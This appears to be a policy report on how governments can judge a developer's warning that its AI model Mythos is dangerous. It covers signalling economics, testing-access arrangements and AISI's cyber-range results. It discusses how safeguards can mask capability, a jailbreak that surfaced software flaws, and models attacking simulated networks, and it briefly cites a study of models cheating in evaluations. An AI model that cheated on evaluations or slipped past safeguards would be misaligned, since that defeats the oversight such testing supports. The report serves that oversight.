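Sacks returned to the subject in March 2026, shortly before the Mythos announcement, saying Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", so that developers would have to ask the government before releasing anything. MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic’s Regulatory Plot to Impede AI* (2026), from a conservative advocacy group, reports that he also allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors. If that is right, Anthropic believes its own warnings, and Sacks's disagreement with it is about policy.

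In August, on a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, the investor Gavin Baker said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the company might one day be "the only private company in the world". Baker was repeating a secondhand account, and an Anthropic spokeswoman called it "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange and Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with little revenue or low spending on training. Amodei made the same defence in 2025, when he argued that Anthropic did not support SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, until the bill exempted all but the biggest developers (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

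Those exemptions answer the charge about start-ups fairly well. They matter less to the competition between Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, and developers that publish theirs. In July, during a dispute over open models, Google and OpenAI signed a letter that Anthropic would not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), this left Anthropic alone in defending the closed business model that all three depend on. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models, and he called less capable ones "a public good". He still wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including advanced chips going to authoritarian governments. Such controls could protect both the public and Anthropic's sales, so the policy alone doesn't show why Anthropic supports it.

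Anthropic also had defenders outside the company. The investor Reid Hoffman took its side when Sacks first made the accusation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Kahn thought Sacks had set up a false choice between regulation and competition. He argued that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small ones do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

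Sacks's accusation is a prediction that Anthropic will warn of danger whether or not there is much to fear. He first made it almost six months before the Mythos announcement, so it was not a judgement on the evidence for that model.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed how far a listener can trust a better-informed speaker who has an interest in the outcome. Their model covers what economists now call cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot check. The speaker knows some fact and the listener chooses how to act on it, but the speaker would prefer a somewhat different action from the one that suits the listener. Crawford and Sobel showed that the speaker can then convey only rough information, and that it gets rougher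 as the two parties' interests diverge.

Their main example can be applied to a danger claim. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and an official wants the strength of the response to match the true level. The developer wants a response 0.1 stronger than that. The official cannot trust exact figures, because the developer would inflate them. The developer can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The official responds at 0.15 to the lower message and at 0.65 to the higher one, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower response, and above 0.3 it prefers the higher one, so it gains nothing by lying. If the developer wants a response at least 0.25 stronger than the true level, the official learns nothing from what it says.

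In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed how an act that takes effort can convince people when words alone would not. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is. If able people find studying easier, they may take a degree while less able people decide it is not worth the effort. The degree then shows ability even if the course taught nothing useful. It would not show ability if both groups found studying equally hard.

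Withholding a model is therefore a good signal of danger only if developers lose more, on balance, by withholding a harmless model than a dangerous one. They may, because withholding either kind loses sales, but withholding a dangerous one also avoids lawsuits and scandal. If the publicity from a warning is worth more than the lost sales, though, developers of both kinds will issue one.

In an invented example, an official initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 0.3. The developer would warn with probability 0.9 if the model were dangerous and 0.3 if it were harmless. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous and 270 of those lead to warnings, as do 210 of the 700 harmless ones. So 270 of the 480 warnings are true, and a warning should raise the official's belief from 0.3 to 0.56. The belief should rise much further if warnings hurt developers and those with harmless models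 seldom issue them, but it should hardly move if warnings benefit developers, since those with harmless models would then warn almost as often.

| | Chance of a warning if the model is harmless | Belief in danger after a warning | Belief in danger if there is no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Warning is costly | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Warning pays | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

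Sacks in effect puts Anthropic in the bottom row, while Ball and Willison put it nearer the row above. Sacks could agree completely with the other two about the announcement and still draw the opposite conclusion from it.

The example assumes that the consequences of warning deter only false warnings, but in practice they may also deter true ones. Suppose the developer of a dangerous model would warn with probability 0.4 instead of 0.9, while the probability of a false warning stays at 0.05. A warning then raises the belief that the model is dangerous to 0.77. Without a warning, that belief is 0.21 instead of 0.04, so officials can take much less reassurance from a developer's silence. A government that wants honest warnings should therefore avoid punishing developers simply for issuing them.

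### What Anthropic gave up and what it gained

Anthropic gave up two months of general sales by withholding Mythos Preview in April and waiting until June to sell Fable 5, a model of the same class. Nobody has published an estimate of the lost revenue. The loss may have been modest, since Logan Graham of Anthropic had said the company never formally planned to make Mythos Preview generally available.

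The $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing participants equalled a little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue. Mint reported that the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $30 billion the day before the announcement, or about $82 million a day. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because they are valued at the price it charges for the model, which is normally more than the model costs to run. They also introduced the product to some of the world's largest software buyers. Mint expected participants eventually to pay five times the price of Opus, the previous model, but profit would not necessarily rise as much, because a more capable model may cost far more to run.

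A shortage of computing power would have further reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by restricting access, because it couldn't have served more customers anyway. The evidence for a shortage is weak. Tangermann, in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*, reports that one source told the *Wall Street Journal* that wider access would leave too little computing power for the government's own use. Anthropic denied this. Officials can ask the company for its April capacity figures, which would help settle the question.

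After the warning, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, Kahn reported, citing Bloomberg, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in a May funding round. Demand for its coding tools drove part of that growth, and nobody can say how much the warning contributed. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, according to flyingpenguin's *The National Academies Launders Mythos*. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an opinion article written soon after the April announcement, had already linked the warning to the company's hopes for a listing. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors think its technology is far ahead. It also risks more by lying, because investors can sue over false statements, but a prediction that the consequences "could be severe" is hard to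 prove false.

The fundraising also affects how much weight to give Anthropic's partners. Mint took the participation of large software companies, including Google, a direct competitor, as a sign that the threat was credible. The flyingpenguin blog, which is hostile to Anthropic, points out that several of the firms trying Mythos were investors in Anthropic. These investors would know if the model were useless, but they also gain when people think highly of it.

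The warning also improved Anthropic's standing with the US government. In April the Pentagon still listed the company as a supply chain risk. By about the end of the month, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had called Mythos a "separate national security moment", according to Tangermann. Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, predicted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) that national security clearances would come to matter as much to a leading developer's valuation as its computing power. But officials who accepted that Mythos was dangerous also had a reason to limit who could buy it, and the White House used that reason within weeks.

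The penalty most likely to deter a false warning would be a later loss of credibility. Sacks wrote that people were asking whether Anthropic was the AI industry's "boy who cried wolf", and he predicted "a serious credibility problem" for the company if the threats did not materialise. Only a developer whose warning turns out to be false would lose credibility this way, so this is the kind of penalty that Spence's argument requires. The hashes that Anthropic published in April add to the penalty, because they commit the company to documents that outsiders expect to read. But it is hard to tell whether a warning was false. If no wave of attacks arrives, Anthropic can credit the partners who patched the flaws, and its critics can reply that there was never much danger. OpenAI suffered no obvious lasting damage from its GPT-2 warning, although many researchers considered it false.

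The money Anthropic gave up was a small amount for a company of its size, and a developer with a much less dangerous model might well have paid as much for the same publicity. Withholding Mythos Preview is therefore weak evidence that the model is dangerous. The specific flaws it found in OpenBSD and the Linux kernel are better evidence, because a model without real ability could not have found them, whatever its developer's motives.

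### When the developer wants to sell

A developer that wants to release a model gains by making it sound safe. By June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model that we’ve made safe for general use" and planned to charge subscribers separately for it from 23 June, according to Gizmodo's *Class of AI Models Hyped as Scarily Powerful Apparently Scared the Government*. When the US government objected to a jailbreak, Anthropic said the software flaws the model had found through the jailbreak were minor and that other public models could find them too. Gizmodo found it odd that the company was playing down the dangers of models it had promoted as a threat.

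Critics had used much the same argument against Anthropic in April, when Schneier wrote that a security company had found the Mythos flaws with older, cheaper public models. The April and June disputes concerned different flaws, so Anthropic may have been right both times. But each time the company chose the comparison that suited its aims.

A developer's claim that its model is safe can be as weak as evidence as a warning that it is dangerous. Suppose the same official thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a model is dangerous, and the developer, which wants to sell it, would call it safe with a probability of 0.95 if it were harmless and 0.6 if it were dangerous. The claim that it is safe should then lower the official's estimate only to 0.21. If the developer would call a dangerous model safe with a probability of only 0.1, the estimate should fall to 0.04. An official who discounted Anthropic's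 warning in April because the company had something to gain should have discounted its reassurance in June for the same reason.

A developer's statements deserve more weight when they go against its own interest. In April, Anthropic admitted that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical, which made its warning slightly less impressive and so the rest of its account slightly more believable. However, small concessions can be a tactic. The Straits Times cites research going back to the 1940s which found that speakers are more persuasive when they acknowledge the weaknesses in their argument, especially with sceptical audiences. An official should ask how much the developer stood to lose by making a concession. A developer risks almost nothing by admitting that one flaw among thousands is minor, but it may lose customers if it reports a serious failure of its safeguards in the week of a launch. It is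 hard to see why a developer would invent such a failure.

### What officials gain from believing or doubting

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that it is rare for any organisation "to suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, made a similar point about companies' heads of security and the firms that sell them products. He said they have a "rational incentive" to point out the worst possible consequences, even if they privately expect only a fraction of them. Many of his academic colleagues, who have less to sell, thought Mythos was "pretty much what was expected". According to Scientific American, both men also attributed part of the regulators' response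 to institutional self-preservation.

Officials face a similar imbalance. If a minister ignores a warning and hackers then empty bank accounts, the public will know she ignored it. If she acts on a false alarm, the result is usually some wasted meetings and a delayed product. Suppose she expects ten times as much blame for ignoring a true warning as for acting on a false one. She then minimizes the blame she expects by acting whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in eleven, or about 0.09. At the 0.3 chance in the invented example, she would act even before the developer said anything.

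That may still be good policy, since the harm to the public could also be ten times as large. But it means her decision to act reveals little about the evidence she has seen. Bessent and Powell, for instance, had reason to call the bank meeting in April even if they had seen no test results.

Parts of the US government also "clamored for access" to the model, according to *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal. Intelligence agencies had a particular interest because, as Mint explains, the United States has long hoarded undiscovered software flaws to exploit against adversaries, including some in American software used abroad. If Glasswing's partners patched enough flaws, many of those in the hoard could become useless. An agency that relies on such flaws has reason to call the model dangerous and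 to want few others to have it, even if it has no fear of criminals. The White House's objection to wider access served that interest, whether or not it was meant to, and so did the reported concern about keeping enough computing power for the government.

A warning can also bring an agency new powers. The executive order of 2 June directed the NSA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, SecureWorld reported. The NSA can also designate which models the voluntary review covers. The Treasury, whose secretary had pressed for action, will help run a new clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes patches. Agencies that gain authority from a threat are not neutral judges of its size, though these assignments may be sensible and the officials may not have been seeking anything for their departments.

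Officials who oppose regulation have reasons to doubt a warning. Sacks argued in August that a testing agency, his "DMV for AI", would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. It would suit anyone with that view if Mythos turned out to be ordinary. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that the president postponed a broader version of the order in May, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology leaders. The version he signed asks developers for up to 30 days of access before they release a model to other trusted partners. It imposes no licensing, so if Anthropic hoped its warning would produce a permissioning regime, it did not get one.

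An official who changes position against his own preference is more informative than one who was alarmed or dismissive from the start. JD Vance had championed deregulation before a briefing on Mythos worried him, so his concern is harder to attribute to self-interest. It shows that the briefing was persuasive, but a government had to get access to the model to find out whether the briefing was accurate.

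## How a government gets to test the model

In the United States and Britain, a government body can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to provide it. The European Commission has had legal powers over developers since August 2026, but it began by asking for information, and the EU agency that obtained a Mythos model negotiated for it.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI negotiates a separate testing agreement with each developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, which they later renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

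These agreements give testers much more access than an ordinary customer gets. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and that experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that the testing can take place in classified environments, which would let officials use secret information, such as how foreign hackers work.

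But CAISI cannot force a developer to provide anything, and in May it still had no permanent basis in law. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) that CAISI lacked the technical staff and computing power of the big technology companies. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

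CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders and its independence. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April before officials pushed him out, reportedly because the White House was worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. By autumn the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could now mute findings the technology industry dislikes, while others hope the closer connection will bring the centre more money.

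### The order of 2 June and its unpublished framework

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created another way for the government to test models, centred on an intelligence agency, the NSA. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models do well enough on classified tests to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the trusted partners who receive it next. The order does not give any agency the power to require a licence or permit for a release.

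The benchmarks measure only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not count as covered, so the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to test it.

Under the order, the 30 days fall before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The law firm Taft reports this correctly in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, but JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) puts the 30 days before the developer releases the model to the public.

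Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, so a rule requiring government access a full 30 days before that would have given officials the model by 8 March. Bessent and Powell could then have had a month of test results when they met the banks. A rule tied to public release would not have given officials any access, because Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public.

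Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still follow the text of the order. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order tells the NSA to build its benchmarks whether or not developers cooperate, and Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers therefore cannot opt out of the agency's oversight. However, to run the benchmarks on an unreleased model, the NSA needs a copy of the model or a connection to it, and nothing in the order obliges a developer to provide either. The agency can test the model as a customer once it is on sale, but that is too late to advise on the release.

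The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish a review's results or say that one had taken place. The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

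GPT-6 Astra is the clearest known case of a model going through this review. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted it and called the process "productive", CBS News reported. The public heard about the review from the developer but did not learn what the government found.

The NSA has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass published questions and attackers might get ideas from them. But it could still name the models it has tested and give its general conclusions. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September relies mainly on the companies' own controls and on auditors they hire, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

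### Britain's access and Washington's influence over it

AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, also depends on developers' consent. It got Mythos Preview early enough to publish results within a week of the announcement, and it tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Anthropic did not give AISI a later model, Mythos 5.1, which the company said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

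Mint, citing Politico, reported in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic seems to have followed the request.

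Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Testing these models may be enough to follow the general progress of AI, but not to check a warning about a particular model that AISI cannot access.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again share models with AISI before release, though it is unclear whether Anthropic then gave AISI Mythos 5.1. Washington had restricted and restored AISI's access within a few weeks, and Britain had no legal means of preventing the restriction.

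### What the European Commission can demand

On 2 August, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the EU's AI Act, gained powers over developers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. A developer that gives misleading answers risks a fine.

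The office sent its first requests in late August, but it is uncertain whether the model developers had to reply. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. However, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems (the products built on models), a company does not have to answer a simple request.

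The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews linked the requests to incidents in which the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had first reviewed the companies' voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient.

Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act governs models that developers place on the EU market. It may not cover a model that a developer only tests internally or shares only with American partners, and many claims of danger are about such models.

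The European Commission does not appear to have used its power to evaluate a model yet. In late November it was still collecting advice on one way to do so, embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work for an extended period with employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and records. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the method in January 2027.

### What a tester should ask for

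A government official negotiating access to a model should ask for the exact checkpoint the developer will release, a version with the safeguards off, enough computing power, the developer's raw results and the freedom to publish. Developers can meet most of these requests when they want to. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said in November it would give four outside assessors checkpoints, source code and its training and evaluation data.

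A checkpoint is one saved version of a model, and checkpoints from different stages of training can differ in ability. A government that tests an early checkpoint may conclude that the model cannot do something the released version can. It may also report a weakness in the safeguards that the developer has since fixed. To check whether the weights have changed, the tester can ask the developer for a hash of them at the time of the test and another on the day of release. If the developer reports both hashes honestly and they match, the weights are the same.

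A tester who leaves the model's safeguards on can mistake refusal for inability. Suppose a model without safeguards completes a harmful task in 60 of 100 attempts, and its safeguards block nine attempts in ten. The tester would see about six successes and might think the model is bad at the task. Anyone who later found a reliable jailbreak would succeed close to 60 times.

The tester also needs the version with the safeguards on, to see how easily people can get past them. Developers can switch off filters that run alongside the model. But training a model to refuse changes its weights, so a version without that training is a different checkpoint from the one the public will get. Testers can give both versions the same difficult but harmless tasks to check that they are about equally capable.

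If testers have too little computing power, a true warning can look false. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts at an attack, a tester who runs ten attempts has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing a success. With 200 attempts the chance is 98 per cent. Criminals can also keep trying, and may need only one success. CAISI's shortage of computing power is therefore a reason for caution when it finds that a model failed. A very large budget can exaggerate the danger if no likely attacker could afford it, so testers should report what they spent alongside the success rate.

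The developer's raw results should include its failed attempts, every set-up it tried, any help people gave the model, and full records of what the model did. A published success rate may come from only the best of ten set-ups, and the records may show that the model found the answer online instead of working it out.

Raw results would have helped a tester check Anthropic's count of software flaws. Anthropic's contractors agreed with 89 per cent of the model's severity ratings in the 198 reports they reviewed, but those reports were not a random sample. A tester with the full list could have drawn a random sample of 198. If reviewers had agreed with the same share of ratings in that sample, the rate for the whole list would probably have been within about four percentage points of 89 per cent.

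If testers need the developer's permission to publish, the public will tend to see the results that suit the developer. A developer that has issued a warning might approve a report confirming the model's ability and block one showing that older models do almost as well. Testers have good reasons to withhold some details, such as unpatched flaws. The European Commission asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state what was left out and whether the omissions affect the conclusions. A reasonable rule would let developers request cuts for security reasons but leave the conclusions to the testers. Testers should also be free to list what they requested but did not get.

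### What voluntary access costs, and whether the law does better

When access is voluntary, the developer can set the terms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos in late May, but negotiations over the type and scope of that access took months. The White House's restrictions on foreign access also complicated the talks.

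The developer can also decide who gets the model and when. JPMorgan Chase had Mythos Preview in April, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA did not get it until June. A government that receives a model late has to respond to the warning before it can test the model, as most governments did that spring.

Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill also have a reason to soften their findings, because a developer that dislikes their report can refuse them its next model. There is no public evidence that this has influenced AISI or CAISI. Independent verification requires testers whom the developer neither controls nor selects. Voluntary access meets only part of that standard, because even though Anthropic did not control AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, it chose to let AISI run them.

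Defenders of voluntary access can reply that it has so far produced faster results and deeper testing than legal powers have. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview nearly four months before the Commission's powers took effect. CAISI had tested models without their safeguards, while the Commission's first formal step was to send questions. The table compares what is publicly known about access to three groups of models.

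| Model | US government | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5 | CAISI testing Mythos Preview by 21 April | Published results on Mythos Preview by 14 April | Received Mythos 5 in September |
| GPT-6 Astra, launched 3 September | OpenAI submitted it; date not public | Tested it before release | Received it about a week after launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not public | Had not received it as of September | Had not received it as of September |

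Voluntary access has the better record, but the comparison is a little unfair because the law had been enforceable for only four months by December. The Commission's powers may also have helped ENISA get access, even though no one formally used them. The agency received both models in September, soon after the powers took effect, and the Commission had warned that it would request access if necessary. The Commission has not said whether that pressure led to the access, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

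A legal right to test a model does not guarantee a good test. Testers need the developer's engineers to explain the model's tools and prepare a version without safeguards, and a reluctant company could do only the minimum. The Commission would probably learn most from a developer that cooperated willingly but knew it could not refuse.

A power to compel access would be most useful, but also hardest to use, for a model like Mythos 5.1, which neither AISI nor ENISA had received by September. If the Commission demanded the model while the White House was asking Anthropic to keep it in the United States, the company would have to defy one of them, and it has more to fear from its own government.

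## Testing what the model can do

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is the fullest public example of a government independently testing a developer's claim that its model is dangerous. Anthropic supplied the model, but AISI wrote and ran the tests. It used short puzzles that each test one hacking skill, and two long simulated attacks that require many skills in sequence.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

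In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to break into a small practice system and find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers called a "flag". This may require working out how a compiled program operates or exploiting a security flaw, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Scoring needs no human judgement, because the model either produces the right sequence or doesn't.

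AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* groups 70 tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. Of these, 18 are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years and 8 for experts with more than ten.

The AI Security Institute also limits how many tokens (words and parts of words) a model can read and write in each attempt, which limits how long it can keep working. In April the institute allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones, and averaged the results over five attempts.

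Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives the other scores from AISI's charts: about 93 per cent on practitioner tasks, 85 per cent on apprentice tasks and 95 per cent on the easiest. The model probably did better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks because it had 20 times as many tokens for the practitioner tasks.

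The expert score may depend on very few tasks. If AISI used the same eight expert tasks in April as in July, always solving one task instead of always failing it would raise the model's score by 12.5 percentage points.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model begins with access to the network, as if someone had already stolen a password, and must explore it, move from machine to machine and take control of everything. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

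Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, counting everything the model read, wrote and reasoned through. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model received a signal when it had completed the whole attack, but none for partial progress. AISI recorded whether each attempt succeeded and how many steps the model completed.

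Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The model did not finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment, so the April test did not show how well it could attack that equipment.

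Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos checkpoint each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Anthropic had also given the newer checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The April results, which British ministers cited in their letter to businesses, came from an earlier and apparently weaker version. Epoch AI found that some people who judged Mythos Preview to be close to GPT-5.5 were looking at results for that earlier version.

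### How much ten attempts can tell

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts might not succeed 30 per cent of the time if AISI ran more attempts. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result. If the true success rate is p, the chance of exactly k successes in ten attempts is C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of ten.

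The bottom of the interval, about 7 per cent, is the success rate at which a model would get three or more successes in 10 attempts only 2.5 per cent of the time. The top, about 65 per cent, is the success rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. For 6 successes in 10, the same calculation gives about 26 to 88 per cent.

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | 95 per cent interval | Finished Cooling Tower |
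|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% | No |
| Mythos Preview, April test | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% | No success reported |

The results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence that the newer Mythos checkpoint was better than the earlier one. The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap a great deal. Together they succeeded in nine of 20 attempts, and if they were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine successes by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes an improvement more likely, although AISI did not report how many attempts the earlier checkpoint had on that range.

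The average number of steps is more useful for comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, because it also counts progress in failed attempts. But the steps differ in difficulty, so an average of 22 out of 32 does not mean the model was about two-thirds of the way to being a competent attacker.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something at all. Before April, no model had finished The Last Ones, so one genuine success would have shown that a model could. Even if the success rate is 7 per cent per attempt, the bottom of the interval, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But on a real network, each failed attempt might alert someone.

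AISI could narrow the intervals by running more attempts. With about 80, it could estimate a success rate near 30 per cent to within roughly ten percentage points either way. AISI reported that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so 80 runs would cost around $6,800, or $34,000 for a model five times as expensive, which a government can afford. But the extra attempts would only improve the estimate for The Last Ones. AISI would need more ranges to learn how the model performs on other networks.

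### What the test confirmed

AISI's test confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack without human help once someone had directed it to attack and given it access to a small, poorly defended network. The model also outperformed the earlier models AISI had tested. These findings support Anthropic's general claim that the model was unusually good at hacking.

AISI did not test Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in real software. Designers put flaws in the systems AISI uses for its tests, whereas someone searching OpenBSD can't be sure there is one to find, and experts have been examining that code for decades.

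The closest outside test of that ability came from XBOW, a security company. A team of ten experts found that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55 per cent fewer when it could also read the source code, The Decoder reported. Mythos Preview also found flaws in part of Chromium, the software on which Google's Chrome browser is built, where earlier models had produced only false alarms. But XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. The tests support Anthropic's claim about what Mythos could do, but the GPT-5.5 results weaken any claim that only Mythos could do it.

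The AI Security Institute's test ranges also lacked much of what protects a real company, including security staff watching for intruders and software to detect and block them. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

The test also did not show whether criminals could get the model to help them, because AISI normally runs its cyber tests with developers' filters off. The results provide little evidence that withholding Mythos Preview would give defenders much more time, since GPT-5.5 matched the first result within weeks.

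In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with length measured by the time human experts need. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than that trend predicted. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of faster progress.

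### Opposite headlines from the same report

Journalists drew different conclusions from AISI's April report. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* treated it as confirmation of Anthropic's warning. AISI's report does not use the word "unprecedented", although no earlier model had finished the range. The Decoder's headline was more precise because it specified that the networks were weakly defended.

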